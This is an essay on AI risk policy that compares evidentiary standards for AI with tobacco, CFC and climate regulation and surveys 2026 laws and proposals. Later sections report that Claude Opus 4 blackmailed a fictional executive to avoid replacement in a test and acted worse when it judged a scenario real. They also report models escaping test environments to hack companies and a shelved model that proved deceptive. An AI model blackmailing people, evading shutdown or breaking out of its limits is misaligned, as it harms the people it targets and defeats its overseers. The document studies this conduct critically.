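The International AI Safety Report of January 2025, written by 96 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, said that policymakers face an "evidence dilemma". If they act on limited evidence, their rules may prove ineffective or unnecessary. If they wait for stronger evidence, a sudden leap in AI capabilities "could leave society unprepared or even make mitigation impossible". A California State Assembly analysis of an early draft of SB 53 quoted this passage, and the report's 2026 edition discussed the dilemma again.

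Requiring more evidence before regulating AI reduces false alarms but raises the risk of missing real hazards. Fast progress also makes waiting for evidence less useful. By the time researchers finish testing one AI model, its developer may have released a more capable one, and the results may no longer apply.

In a 2024 article, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, seventeen researchers, including Rishi Bommasani, argued that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers pursue "highly committal policy". In the meantime, they wanted researchers to catalogue the risks and estimate how much AI adds to each, and policymakers to plan which responses would suit which circumstances. In 2025 the same researchers and three others recommended that governments help produce the evidence by encouraging testing before release, requiring companies to disclose their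 safety practices, tracking harms after release, and protecting outside researchers who probe models in good faith.

Casper and colleagues accept that evidence is indispensable but argue that waiting for it favours risks that are easy to study. They give several reasons why the record is biased:

- Companies choose what to disclose. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users, and Microsoft never published a report explaining why.
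- Some harms are hard to measure. Developers can train a model to stop making openly prejudiced statements, but it may keep subtler biases that simple tests miss.
- A good record can mislead. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it broke apart on its tenth.
- Technology companies fund or employ many of the people who study AI.

They apply the last point to the 2024 article. Five of its authors had undisclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect. A note was later added to the article that some affiliations were missing, but it did not list them. Such ties do not make the argument wrong.

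Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a nutrition label is a process rule. They concede that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule. But they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these help to supply what is missing. Their 15 proposals are all evidence-seeking rules or institutions:

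- Governments would set up AI institutes and keep a register of advanced models.
- Developers would document each model's intended uses and basic features, their security measures, their computing power and their procedures for shutting models down.
- They would assess the risks of their models, commission independent assessments, publish plans for reducing the risks, and monitor how people use the models after release.
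- They would report serious incidents and label AI-generated content.
- The public would see redacted documents and regulators would see the full versions. Courts could compare one company's documents with another's, and the law would protect whistleblowers.

By their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of these measures as of February 2025, and the United States had fully adopted one. California's SB 53 has since required several of them, including published safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection, but it does not require a model register or independent assessments.

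The break-even rule helps show how far the two groups agree. Suppose an AI catastrophe would cost $100 billion. A reporting rule that costs companies $10 million and prevents 1% of the loss is worth having if the probability of catastrophe is above 1%. If banning a model's release costs $5 billion and prevents 20% of the loss, the ban is worth having only if the probability is above 25%. One can therefore demand strong evidence for the ban and little for the reporting rule. The two groups disagree mainly about emphasis and about whether calls for more evidence will also delay the cheap rules.

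Casper and colleagues fear that they will. They print a 1965 statement against tobacco regulation next to a passage from the 2024 letter to Newsom and invite readers to guess which is which. The wording is similar, but honest and dishonest critics ask for evidence in the same words. The National Academy of Sciences committee that advised waiting up to two years before restricting CFCs had a reasonable case, and the critics of the saccharin ban were largely right. A better test of a call for more evidence is whether the people making it would support rules that produce that evidence.

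Casper and colleagues also describe the cost of registering models as "practically negligible". That seems fair for a register, but some of their other proposals would burden companies more. Independent assessments take time and may expose trade secrets, and documents that courts can compare may lead to lawsuits. Casper and colleagues see this legal exposure as an advantage, because companies without a duty to record dangers have a motive to write down as little as possible.

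### Marginal risk and rough probabilities

Martin Casado is a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI. In a December 2024 article that Casper and colleagues quote, he wrote that governments should depart from existing rules only "once we understand the marginal risks of AI relative to existing computer systems". Marginal risk is the risk a new technology adds beyond that of existing technologies. If an attacker has a 1% chance of success using a search engine and a 3% chance using an AI model, the marginal risk is 2 percentage points.

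Casado is right that marginal risk is the quantity to estimate, because an AI rule cannot prevent harm that people would do anyway. The California group also told policymakers to focus on marginal risk, and SB 53 excludes risks from information that is already public in a similar form. But Casado goes further and wants officials to understand the marginal risk before they regulate. Companies hold much of the data needed to estimate it, and they could prolong the uncertainty by keeping that data private. This objection is stronger against his view of disclosure rules than against his view of bans.

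The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI Snake Oil* (2024) that estimating the risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual tasks, is "not meaningful", because there is no past data to calibrate the predictions. Tokson replies that forecasters can break the question into parts that do have precedents, estimate the probability of each part, and multiply the results. The precedents include past progress in AI, systems that pursued the wrong goal, and species that humans have driven to extinction.

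Multiplying uncertain probabilities gives an even more uncertain result. Suppose someone estimates a 50% chance that developers build AI far more capable than people, a 40% chance that such AI would pursue harmful goals, and a 20% chance that this would end in catastrophe. The product is 4%. If each estimate could be half or double its stated value, the product could be anywhere from 0.5% to 32%. Chemists could measure the reaction rates behind their ozone estimates, but nobody can measure the last probability in the AI calculation without causing the catastrophe.

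Tokson also says that a majority of AI experts put the chance of human extinction or something equivalent at 10% or more. In a large 2023 survey, between 38% and 51% of AI researchers gave a chance that high, depending on the question's wording. Such rough estimates can still justify cheap measures but are a poor basis for choosing between expensive ones.

### A different lesson from Kyoto

James Broughel, an economist at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, draws the opposite lesson from climate policy. His *Rules for Robots* borrows questions that the institute's founder, Fred Smith, asked about the Kyoto Protocol: whether the hazard is real, how bad it is, and whether policy can reduce it at a reasonable cost. Broughel argues that a government should answer these questions before choosing between prevention, which relies on regulation, and resilience, which relies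 on markets to make society richer and better able to cope with whatever happens.

Broughel lists eight combinations of answers to these questions. Resilience is the better choice in four of them, and either approach could be better in the other four, so he concludes that resilience should be the default. But counting the combinations ignores how likely each one is and how much is at stake. In two of the four that favour resilience, the danger does not exist, and in the other two no policy could achieve the desired result. The same count would have favoured resilience over restrictions on CFCs, because it does not depend on any facts about AI.

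He adds that the United States roughly met its Kyoto Protocol target without ever joining the treaty, which is wrong for the period the treaty covered. American greenhouse gas emissions in 2012 were still almost 5% above their 1990 level, while the treaty had called for a 7% cut.

His warning about the harm precaution can do is stronger. By some estimates, regulation kept golden rice, a crop engineered to prevent vitamin A deficiency, off the market for up to ten years, and people may have died as a result. AI could also speed up the development of medicines, so delaying it could do more harm than restricting cigarettes or hairspray did. He also warns against "Pascal's mugging", the argument that any sacrifice is justified if it reduces even a remote chance of human extinction. He would require empirical evidence of the problem and proof that the proposed solution will work.

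That remedy goes too far, since proof of an unprecedented catastrophe may come only when it happens. Broughel partly concedes this, admitting that waiting to see "may not work for existential risks", though he expects early signs of trouble. He would accept legal limits on software likely to give people easy ways to make dangerous pathogens. He also prefers disclosure rules to direct controls, provided they do not require intrusive audits or reveal trade secrets. On disclosure, he is closer to Casper and colleagues than his general argument suggests.

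In November 2026 Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argued for a different kind of resilience in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they think how fast AI affects society will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's capabilities. They want governments to reform institutions and strengthen society's defences, which they call the most neglected protection against AI risks.

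Many such defences need little evidence about AI to justify them. Fixing insecure software or checking who orders dangerous biological materials would reduce existing threats, so it could be worthwhile even if AI added no risk. But these defences offer less protection if the main danger is a model that its developers cannot control.

### AI companies and tobacco companies

The tobacco comparison has an obvious weakness, because the heads of several AI companies have said publicly that their technology could be catastrophic. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that these warnings also protect the industry. Cigarette companies asked for more research on the harm their products were doing, whereas AI executives, in his view, draw attention to future disasters so that politicians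 will neglect current problems such as discrimination and deepfakes, and will trust the companies to manage the technology. In *Smokescreen*, Hiscott (2025) describes a similar theory but calls it a cynical interpretation.

Kayser-Bril's main evidence is timing. European officials began talking about extinction in 2023, after company leaders had signed open letters about it, and later weakened parts of the EU's AI Act. This sequence fits his theory but does not show why the company leaders gave their warnings. He has no internal documents like those that exposed the cigarette companies, and many of the researchers who give the same warnings do not work for AI companies. The warnings have also helped supporters of regulation such as Wiener, who cited the companies' own statements in defence of SB 1047. Legislators in 1965 had no similar statements about lung cancer from cigarette company presidents.

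The comparison works better for research funding. Hiscott cites a 2020 study of a few prestigious universities, in which 88% of AI faculty had at some point worked for large technology companies or received money from them. This shows how far researchers depend on the industry, but not that its money changed their conclusions. For second-hand smoke, Barnes and Bero found stronger evidence of such influence by comparing the conclusions of reviewers with and without tobacco links.

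A company can warn publicly about a danger and still oppose a particular law against it. The evidence it thinks a government should need before stopping the company is therefore a better guide to its position than its public warnings.

### Who has to prove what

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says that advanced AI could be catastrophic and has asked Congress to regulate it. In June 2026 the company called for mandatory independent testing and for the government to have the power to block or delay dangerous releases, according to Quartz (2026). In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress.

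According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), blocking a model under the bill would require a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) adds that the government would have to prove this to a court.

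The word "imminent" may matter more than the numbers. Neither the 1976 ruling on leaded petrol nor the ozone provision that Congress passed in 1977 required regulators to show that harm was imminent. The ban on CFC sprays would have failed such a test, because scientists expected most of the harm decades later. A 5% chance that a model will help cause a disaster within two years might also fail, however large the disaster. There is still a case for requiring strong evidence in court, because blocking a widely used model would be costly and judges could stop a government from doing it for political reasons.

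The draft would also require independent evaluators to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. Evaluators would only have to register with the department. The companies they assess could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result, though an evaluator might still hope to be hired again. A separate House draft, the Great American AI Act, would have a federal agency license and oversee evaluators, according to DLA Piper's *US Federal*.

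In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that Anthropic's draft bill is weaker than the FRONTIER Act, another federal bill, and may make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. The draft would also override some state laws, as the federal law on cigarette labels did in 1965. Anthropic had written in its *Policy on the AI Exponential* that such preemption "should be surgical". After the draft leaked, the company told reporters that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and would be rewritten.

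OpenAI's leaders have proposed putting the burden of proof on developers. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want AI companies to agree on a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Under this system, which resembles American drug approval, a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

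The proposal does not yet settle how to measure a model's ability or what makes a safeguard adequate. OpenAI's chief scientist suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of about 10. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. DuPont's promise to stop making CFCs if there was credible evidence of harm had a similar gap, because the company never said what evidence would count as credible.

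If-then commitments are meant to close this gap by fixing in advance what evidence will trigger what action. People who disagree about whether a danger will ever appear can still agree on what to do if it does. Neustadt and Fineberg wanted something similar after the swine flu programme.

Anthropic's safety policy is an example. In early 2025 it required stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. That May the company applied them to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. It had not proved that the model was dangerous, so in effect the burden of proof was on showing that it was safe. The weakness of voluntary commitments is that the company sets both the trigger and the response, runs the tests and can change the policy. SB 53 requires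 large developers in California to follow their published frameworks, but lets them choose the triggers.

New York and Illinois have gone somewhat further than California. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). A similar Illinois law will take effect at the same time and will also require independent audits from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

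| Design | What happens without further evidence | Who must show what |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Release is legal after testing | Developers must test for critical harm and take reasonable care to prevent it |
| California and New York laws | Release is legal | Developers must disclose their safety practices, but need not prove safety |
| Illinois law | Release is legal | Developers must also undergo independent audits from 2028 |
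| Anthropic's draft bill | Release is legal | The government must prove an imminent catastrophic risk in court |
| OpenAI leaders' proposal | Companies stop at the agreed limit | Developers must show adequate safeguards |
| If-then commitments | Depends on the commitment | Usually the developer's own tests decide |

The policies that put the heaviest burden on developers either were vetoed or are voluntary. The state laws require developers to supply evidence, but no finding in a report, however serious, automatically stops a release.

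### Evidence that companies hold

All these designs work only if someone can examine the evidence. In November 2026 METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, published an *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, for which Anthropic had given it access to internal data. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. It also said that Anthropic's own risk report in August had understated the acceleration.

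Readers cannot check most of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that publishing it could help other developers move faster, which is plausible for a detailed account of how to speed up AI research. But Anthropic had the most to lose from the evidence and also decided how much of it the public could see.

Five days later Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, and said it had not observed enough acceleration in current models alone to meet the threshold. The June framework had listed AI-accelerated AI development among four catastrophic risks, but the draft bill does not include it as a ground for blocking a model.

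Outsiders could gather more of the evidence themselves in the cases of tobacco, CFCs and climate change. Doctors could count lung cancer deaths without Philip Morris's help, British scientists found the ozone hole with their own instrument, and university researchers made climate projections that matched Exxon's. Independent researchers can test AI models after release, but they cannot see how a company uses an unreleased model or how much faster its research has become. What outsiders can learn about those risks depends on the access that the company grants or the law requires.

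METR's assessment shows that such access is useful even when the public sees only part of the result, because METR could correct the company's account. Redaction remains a problem under disclosure laws. SB 53 lets developers withhold trade secrets and information that could threaten public safety, but they must describe what they removed, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. SB 1047 would have let California's attorney general read the unredacted safety protocol and audit report on request. This would answer Anthropic's concern about helping competitors if officials could keep the documents secret and had the expertise to understand them.

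## What has moved people to act on AI risk

People who think it is too early to act on AI risk often expect clearer signs of danger to appear while there is still time. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that no sign will be clear enough for everyone to accept it.

### Waiting for an alarm

In Yudkowsky's view, a fire alarm is useful mainly because it makes leaving socially safe. Smoke under a door is better evidence of a fire, since most alarms are false. Yet people hesitate over smoke and walk out when an alarm rings, because everyone has heard it and nobody will look foolish for leaving. He expected every sign of approaching AGI to be open to argument. When the program AlphaGo beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016, for example, anyone could reply that Go was easier than it had looked.

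Yudkowsky relied on an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Students filled in questionnaires in a small room while smoke came in through a vent. Of those who were alone, 75% reported it. If three students sitting together had each been just as likely to act, at least one would have reported the smoke 98% of the time (1 − 0.25³), but someone did so in only three of the eight groups. When a student sat with two actors who ignored the smoke, only 10% reported it. In what psychologists call pluralistic ignorance, people who are unsure what the smoke means see each other looking calm and conclude that nothing is wrong. Yudkowsky thinks they also fear looking panicky.

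Eight groups is a small sample, but the 95% confidence interval for the result, about 9% to 76%, is still well below 98%. A psychology textbook from CNM, a college in New Mexico, describes a 2011 analysis of more than 100 bystander studies. People helped less when others were present, but the difference was smaller when the need for help was obvious. In a study of video recordings of public fights, described on the podcast Skeptoid, at least one bystander stepped in about 90% of the time, and more often in busier places. Smoke from a vent might be steam, but a fight is hard to misread, so the experiment is better evidence about ambiguous dangers than about obvious ones. AI risk is still ambiguous.

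Yudkowsky also argued that even leading experts often fail to see a breakthrough coming. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he ran the first one.

Grace (2021), who studies AI forecasts, replied that people rarely wait for alarms and often ignore them. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with actors stayed in the room while a fire alarm rang. She argues that concern usually builds as evidence accumulates, discussion grows and a few people risk embarrassment by speaking early. Her examples include climate change, ozone depletion and recombinant DNA.

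The ozone history supports her. The closest thing to an alarm she found was the 1976 National Academy of Sciences report, but Oregon and Johnson Wax had acted the year before, and the Academy's committee advised a short wait. Recombinant DNA is a clearer case. In 1974, biologists led by Paul Berg called for a pause in some experiments that combined genes from different organisms, though nobody had been harmed. In February 1975, scientists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed on safety rules, despite objections from some colleagues. The US government issued guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them as the feared dangers failed to appear. But the scientists who were worried also ran many of the laboratories, and they gave up little by pausing.

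But concern may build too slowly. Grace herself admits that the process "doesn’t look obviously up to the challenge". MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quotes Yudkowsky's warning that people who wait for certainty will, at best, delay acting "until it’s too late to help much". Smoking killed millions of people while concern was building, and even the CFC spray ban took almost four years.

Grace and Yudkowsky are closer on what to do than their dispute suggests, because both make arguments that support if-then commitments. Yudkowsky says that anyone who wants to wait should set out what they will do and when they will start. Grace points out that fire alarms exist because people built them, and that it is easier to write a cautious policy well before an emergency than to act cautiously during one.

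### How the evidence compares

Some kinds of evidence on AI risk are stronger than others when compared with what people knew about tobacco, CFCs and climate change.

| Kind of evidence | CFCs in 1974 | Smoking in 1954 | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | Reactions that chemists could measure one by one | No agreed mechanism | Arguments about goals and control, with few measurable steps |
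| Laboratory | Reaction rates | Tumours on mice painted with tar | Models that misbehave in tests |
| Real world | CFCs in the air, but no measured ozone loss | Lung cancer patients who had smoked far more than other people | Break-ins to companies' computers, but no catastrophe |
| Expert opinion | A few worried chemists | Divided | Divided, though many researchers see a serious risk |

The main theoretical argument is that an AI system pursuing almost any goal would have reason to acquire resources and avoid shutdown, because both would help it succeed. If developers cannot reliably control which goals a system learns, a very capable one could become dangerous without anyone intending it. This theory is weaker than Molina and Rowland's theory about CFCs, because it can't be used to calculate how likely a given training method is to produce a dangerous goal.

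Laboratory tests partly fill this gap. In June 2025 Anthropic reported giving 16 models from several companies control of email accounts at a fictional firm. In one scenario, the emails showed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. Like the experiments on painted mice, the test used extreme conditions to find out what was possible, so it could not show how often a model would do this in ordinary use. One advantage over the mouse experiments was that researchers tested the product itself, not its effect on another species. In a version where the model had to say whether it thought the situation was real, it used blackmail in 55% of the runs where it said the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it said it was in a test, so tests may miss some bad behaviour.

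Expert forecasts have the least in common with the earlier cases. Yudkowsky cites a survey led by Grace of 352 researchers who had presented at two major AI conferences in 2015. Researchers asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people gave a 50% chance within 44 years. For those asked about automating every occupation, the figure was 121 years. The two questions mean nearly the same thing, so the answers depended heavily on the wording. The Academy's 1976 range for ozone loss was also wide, but its panel could trace most of that uncertainty to particular reaction rates.

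Surveys may still make it easier to act. Grace suggests that people find it less embarrassing to cite other researchers' estimates than to say they are frightened.

AI now has a record of real incidents, which CFCs lacked in 1974. That record is still much thinner than the case-control evidence on smoking in 1954.

### The break-ins of 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, had escaped from an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment* (2026), the models had identified the company as a possible source of material they needed to complete the test.

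Anthropic then searched its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic’s July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet and found six affected runs, or about one in 23,500.

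The first search had missed some records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth break-in, from January, and a wider search of about 481 million transcripts that found nothing else as serious. In all four cases, the model was told in the test instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but an error had left it connected. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that the systems were real, but it found no attempt at concealment.

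Other reports followed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case that the UK AI Security Institute disclosed on 4 August, in which Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions after testers had deliberately connected it to the internet. Meta and Google also confirmed break-ins during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

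These incidents are good evidence that models can break into real companies' systems without anyone intending it, but weaker evidence that models will seek power for themselves. Anthropic's models were taking hacking tests without their usual safeguards, and the reported damage was small. A sceptic can blame a badly configured test, and a worried observer can answer that real users will misconfigure things too. Yudkowsky expected this kind of argument over every warning sign. Lowenstein Sandler says that two companies' disclosures do not establish a pattern across the industry but show that the risk is "no longer hypothetical".

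### What followed, and what had already happened

The break-ins led companies to act. Anthropic began its search because of OpenAI's disclosure, urged other developers to search too, and had announced changes to its security work by the end of August.

The break-ins' effect on governments is much less clear, because several important decisions came first. California and New York adopted their AI safety laws in 2025. In June 2026, a month before OpenAI's disclosure, President Trump signed an order asking companies to share models with the government for evaluation before release. Anthropic called for mandatory testing the same month. The break-ins cannot have caused any of these, though they may have made later proposals easier to defend. By early December, the break-ins had not led to a federal safety law.

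The cause of OpenAI's next major decision is better documented. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) reports that the company dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. So OpenAI acted on laboratory evidence before this model had harmed anyone. The break-in two months earlier may also have made the company more cautious, but OpenAI gave the test results as its reason.

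OpenAI also gave up fairly little by making this decision, because it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, and customers would not have wanted a deceptive model anyway. The decision is still an example of an alarm that people can build, because the company had standards before it saw the results. But those standards were its own, and it could have changed them.

That November, Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano gave some of the starkest warnings yet. Hinton is a pioneer of neural networks, and Christiano helped develop the method of training AI with human feedback. According to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (November 2026), Christiano told an audience in Toronto that the risk of an AI takeover within three years was high. Hinton said that superintelligence was closer than people expected and that nobody knew how to control it.

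The Toronto warnings came too late to explain the laws, the June order or the shelved release. But Hinton has been giving similar warnings since he left Google in 2023, and these may have gradually influenced officials. Grace thought a warning from someone like Stephen Hawking was more like a fire alarm than AlphaGo was, because a respected person takes responsibility for the judgement. By that standard, there have been several alarms about AI. They have made it more respectable to worry, but people still disagree about how worried to be and what to do.

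### What moved voters

Most American voters favoured caution about AI well before the break-ins. Balara (2025) reports in *Voters say go slow on AI development* that 8 in 10 voters in a Fox News poll preferred careful development, while 2 in 10 wanted to move fast to stay ahead of countries like China. In a May 2026 poll described in Fox News' *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation*, 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans put protecting the public interest first. After the break-ins, Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) found that 71% preferred candidates who supported stricter AI guardrails. The questions differed between polls, so the results cannot show whether the break-ins changed voters' opinions.

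Very few voters considered AI the most important issue. In Puck's *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), 1% called it the biggest problem facing the country and another 3% put it second, while 46% put the cost of living first or second. Pew Research Center (2026) asked voters in July what they most wanted candidates to discuss. Economic issues led with 29%, and fewer than 4% named AI. On election day, about 4 in 10 voters named the economy as the top issue and 3 in 10 the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026). In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), a spring survey of senior congressional aides, 6% expected AI or data centres to be among voters' top three issues.

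Governments can still act on an issue that ranks low among the public's worries. Ozone loss also ranked low among Americans' worries when the Montreal Protocol was new. But politicians have less reason to accept large sacrifices for a low-ranking issue.

The worries about AI that polls pick up are mostly close to home:

- Jobs: 70% of Americans thought that AI would reduce the number of job opportunities, according to a March poll by Quinnipiac University (2026).
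- Data centres: 72% opposed having one in their community, in a poll cited by EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026).
- The environment: concern about AI's effects grew over the year, according to PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026).

In *Proceed with Caution*, Whittaker (2026) draws the same conclusion from a survey of 1,000 registered voters for Third Way, a centre-left think tank. The voters worried most about immediate risks to themselves and their families.

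Governments have sometimes acted quickly on such concerns. Pennsylvania approved new rules for data centres in July 2026, when a Quinnipiac analyst told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that noise, water use and taxes troubled residents. Only 24% of the state's voters approved of how the governor was handling data centres. In October 2025 California passed a law requiring operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. The mother of a 14-year-old who had killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot campaigned for the law. The argument that adults may choose their own risks did not apply to a child, just as it had not applied to people who breathed other people's smoke.

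AI was newly prominent in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, in which Democrats won both houses of Congress. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026) reports that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) says AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Campaign groups that favoured AI safety did well and the industry's groups did poorly, but these results are hard to interpret because any group that had backed more Democrats would look successful after such a large national swing.

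Jobs, bills and children therefore probably mattered more to voters than catastrophic risk, though none of these polls shows how many people changed their vote because of AI. The motives also overlap. Someone who wants stricter guardrails may be worried about jobs, children or a disaster, and a law requiring companies to disclose their tests could help with more than one of these.

### Where the comparison weakens

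AI differs from cigarettes, CFCs and greenhouse gases in ways that make it harder to apply the lessons of those cases.

Nobody has measured a dose-response relationship for AI like those for tobacco and CFCs. British doctors who smoked more died of lung cancer more often, and a given quantity of CFCs destroys a predictable amount of ozone. Computing power is the closest thing to a dose in AI law, but it is a poor guide to danger, as Newsom objected. Companies could start to provide better measurements by publishing how often their models take unauthorised actions, as Anthropic did for one set of tests. Regulators could use these rates to compare models, but not to work out the chance of a much larger disaster.

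Restricting AI could also mean giving up far more than banning CFCs from hairspray did. AI may bring medical benefits, it earns large profits, and armed forces want it for intelligence and weapons. This is a strong objection to broad limits on AI, but a weak one to testing or to delaying a single model. For example, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra but kept its existing products on the market.

Rivalry between countries makes restraint harder still, because a government that slows its own companies may fear that another country will gain a military advantage. This was never a serious worry with CFCs. American voters are divided on whether to coordinate AI rules with other countries, with 51% in favour and 49% against in the May Fox News poll. One reply to the fear of losing an advantage is that some precautions are worth taking alone, as cutting CFCs was for the United States, because an accident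 at home would harm a country's own people first. Another is that countries exporting advanced chips could limit access to buyers that follow safety rules, much as the Montreal Protocol restricted trade with non-members. Advanced AI depends on a supply chain with very few producers, and a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's most advanced chips. But chip controls also give rival countries a reason to build their own factories.

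AI changes quickly, which makes the Montreal Protocol's regular reviews a weaker precedent. The Protocol's members had to reconsider its limits at least every four years, whereas OpenAI replaced its shelved model within two months. AI rules could require a new review whenever a model passes a set level of ability, but the regulator would need tests that keep up with new models. Some AI releases are also as hard to reverse as a release of CFCs, because once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that define it, nobody can recall all the copies.

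There is no ready substitute for the most capable general AI. Yoshua Bengio has proposed building systems that explain and predict without pursuing goals of their own, and narrower tools can already do some of what general AI does. But a customer who wants an agent to carry out a long project will not accept a system that only answers questions. The history of refrigerants suggests that regulation can bring substitutes to market, though DuPont had identified a suitable chemical before regulation began.

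An AI catastrophe might come before conclusive evidence of the danger, and this is the hardest difference from tobacco and CFCs to answer. Lung cancer and ozone loss developed over decades, so even late action prevented much of the harm. Near misses may help, because small failures are usually more common than large ones, and airlines have learned a great deal from investigating near misses. The 2026 break-ins are useful in this way. But near misses give warning only if the worst failures resemble the small ones. A model that behaved well until it was powerful enough to escape control would produce no near misses beforehand. To act in time against that danger, governments would have to rely on theory and laboratory tests.
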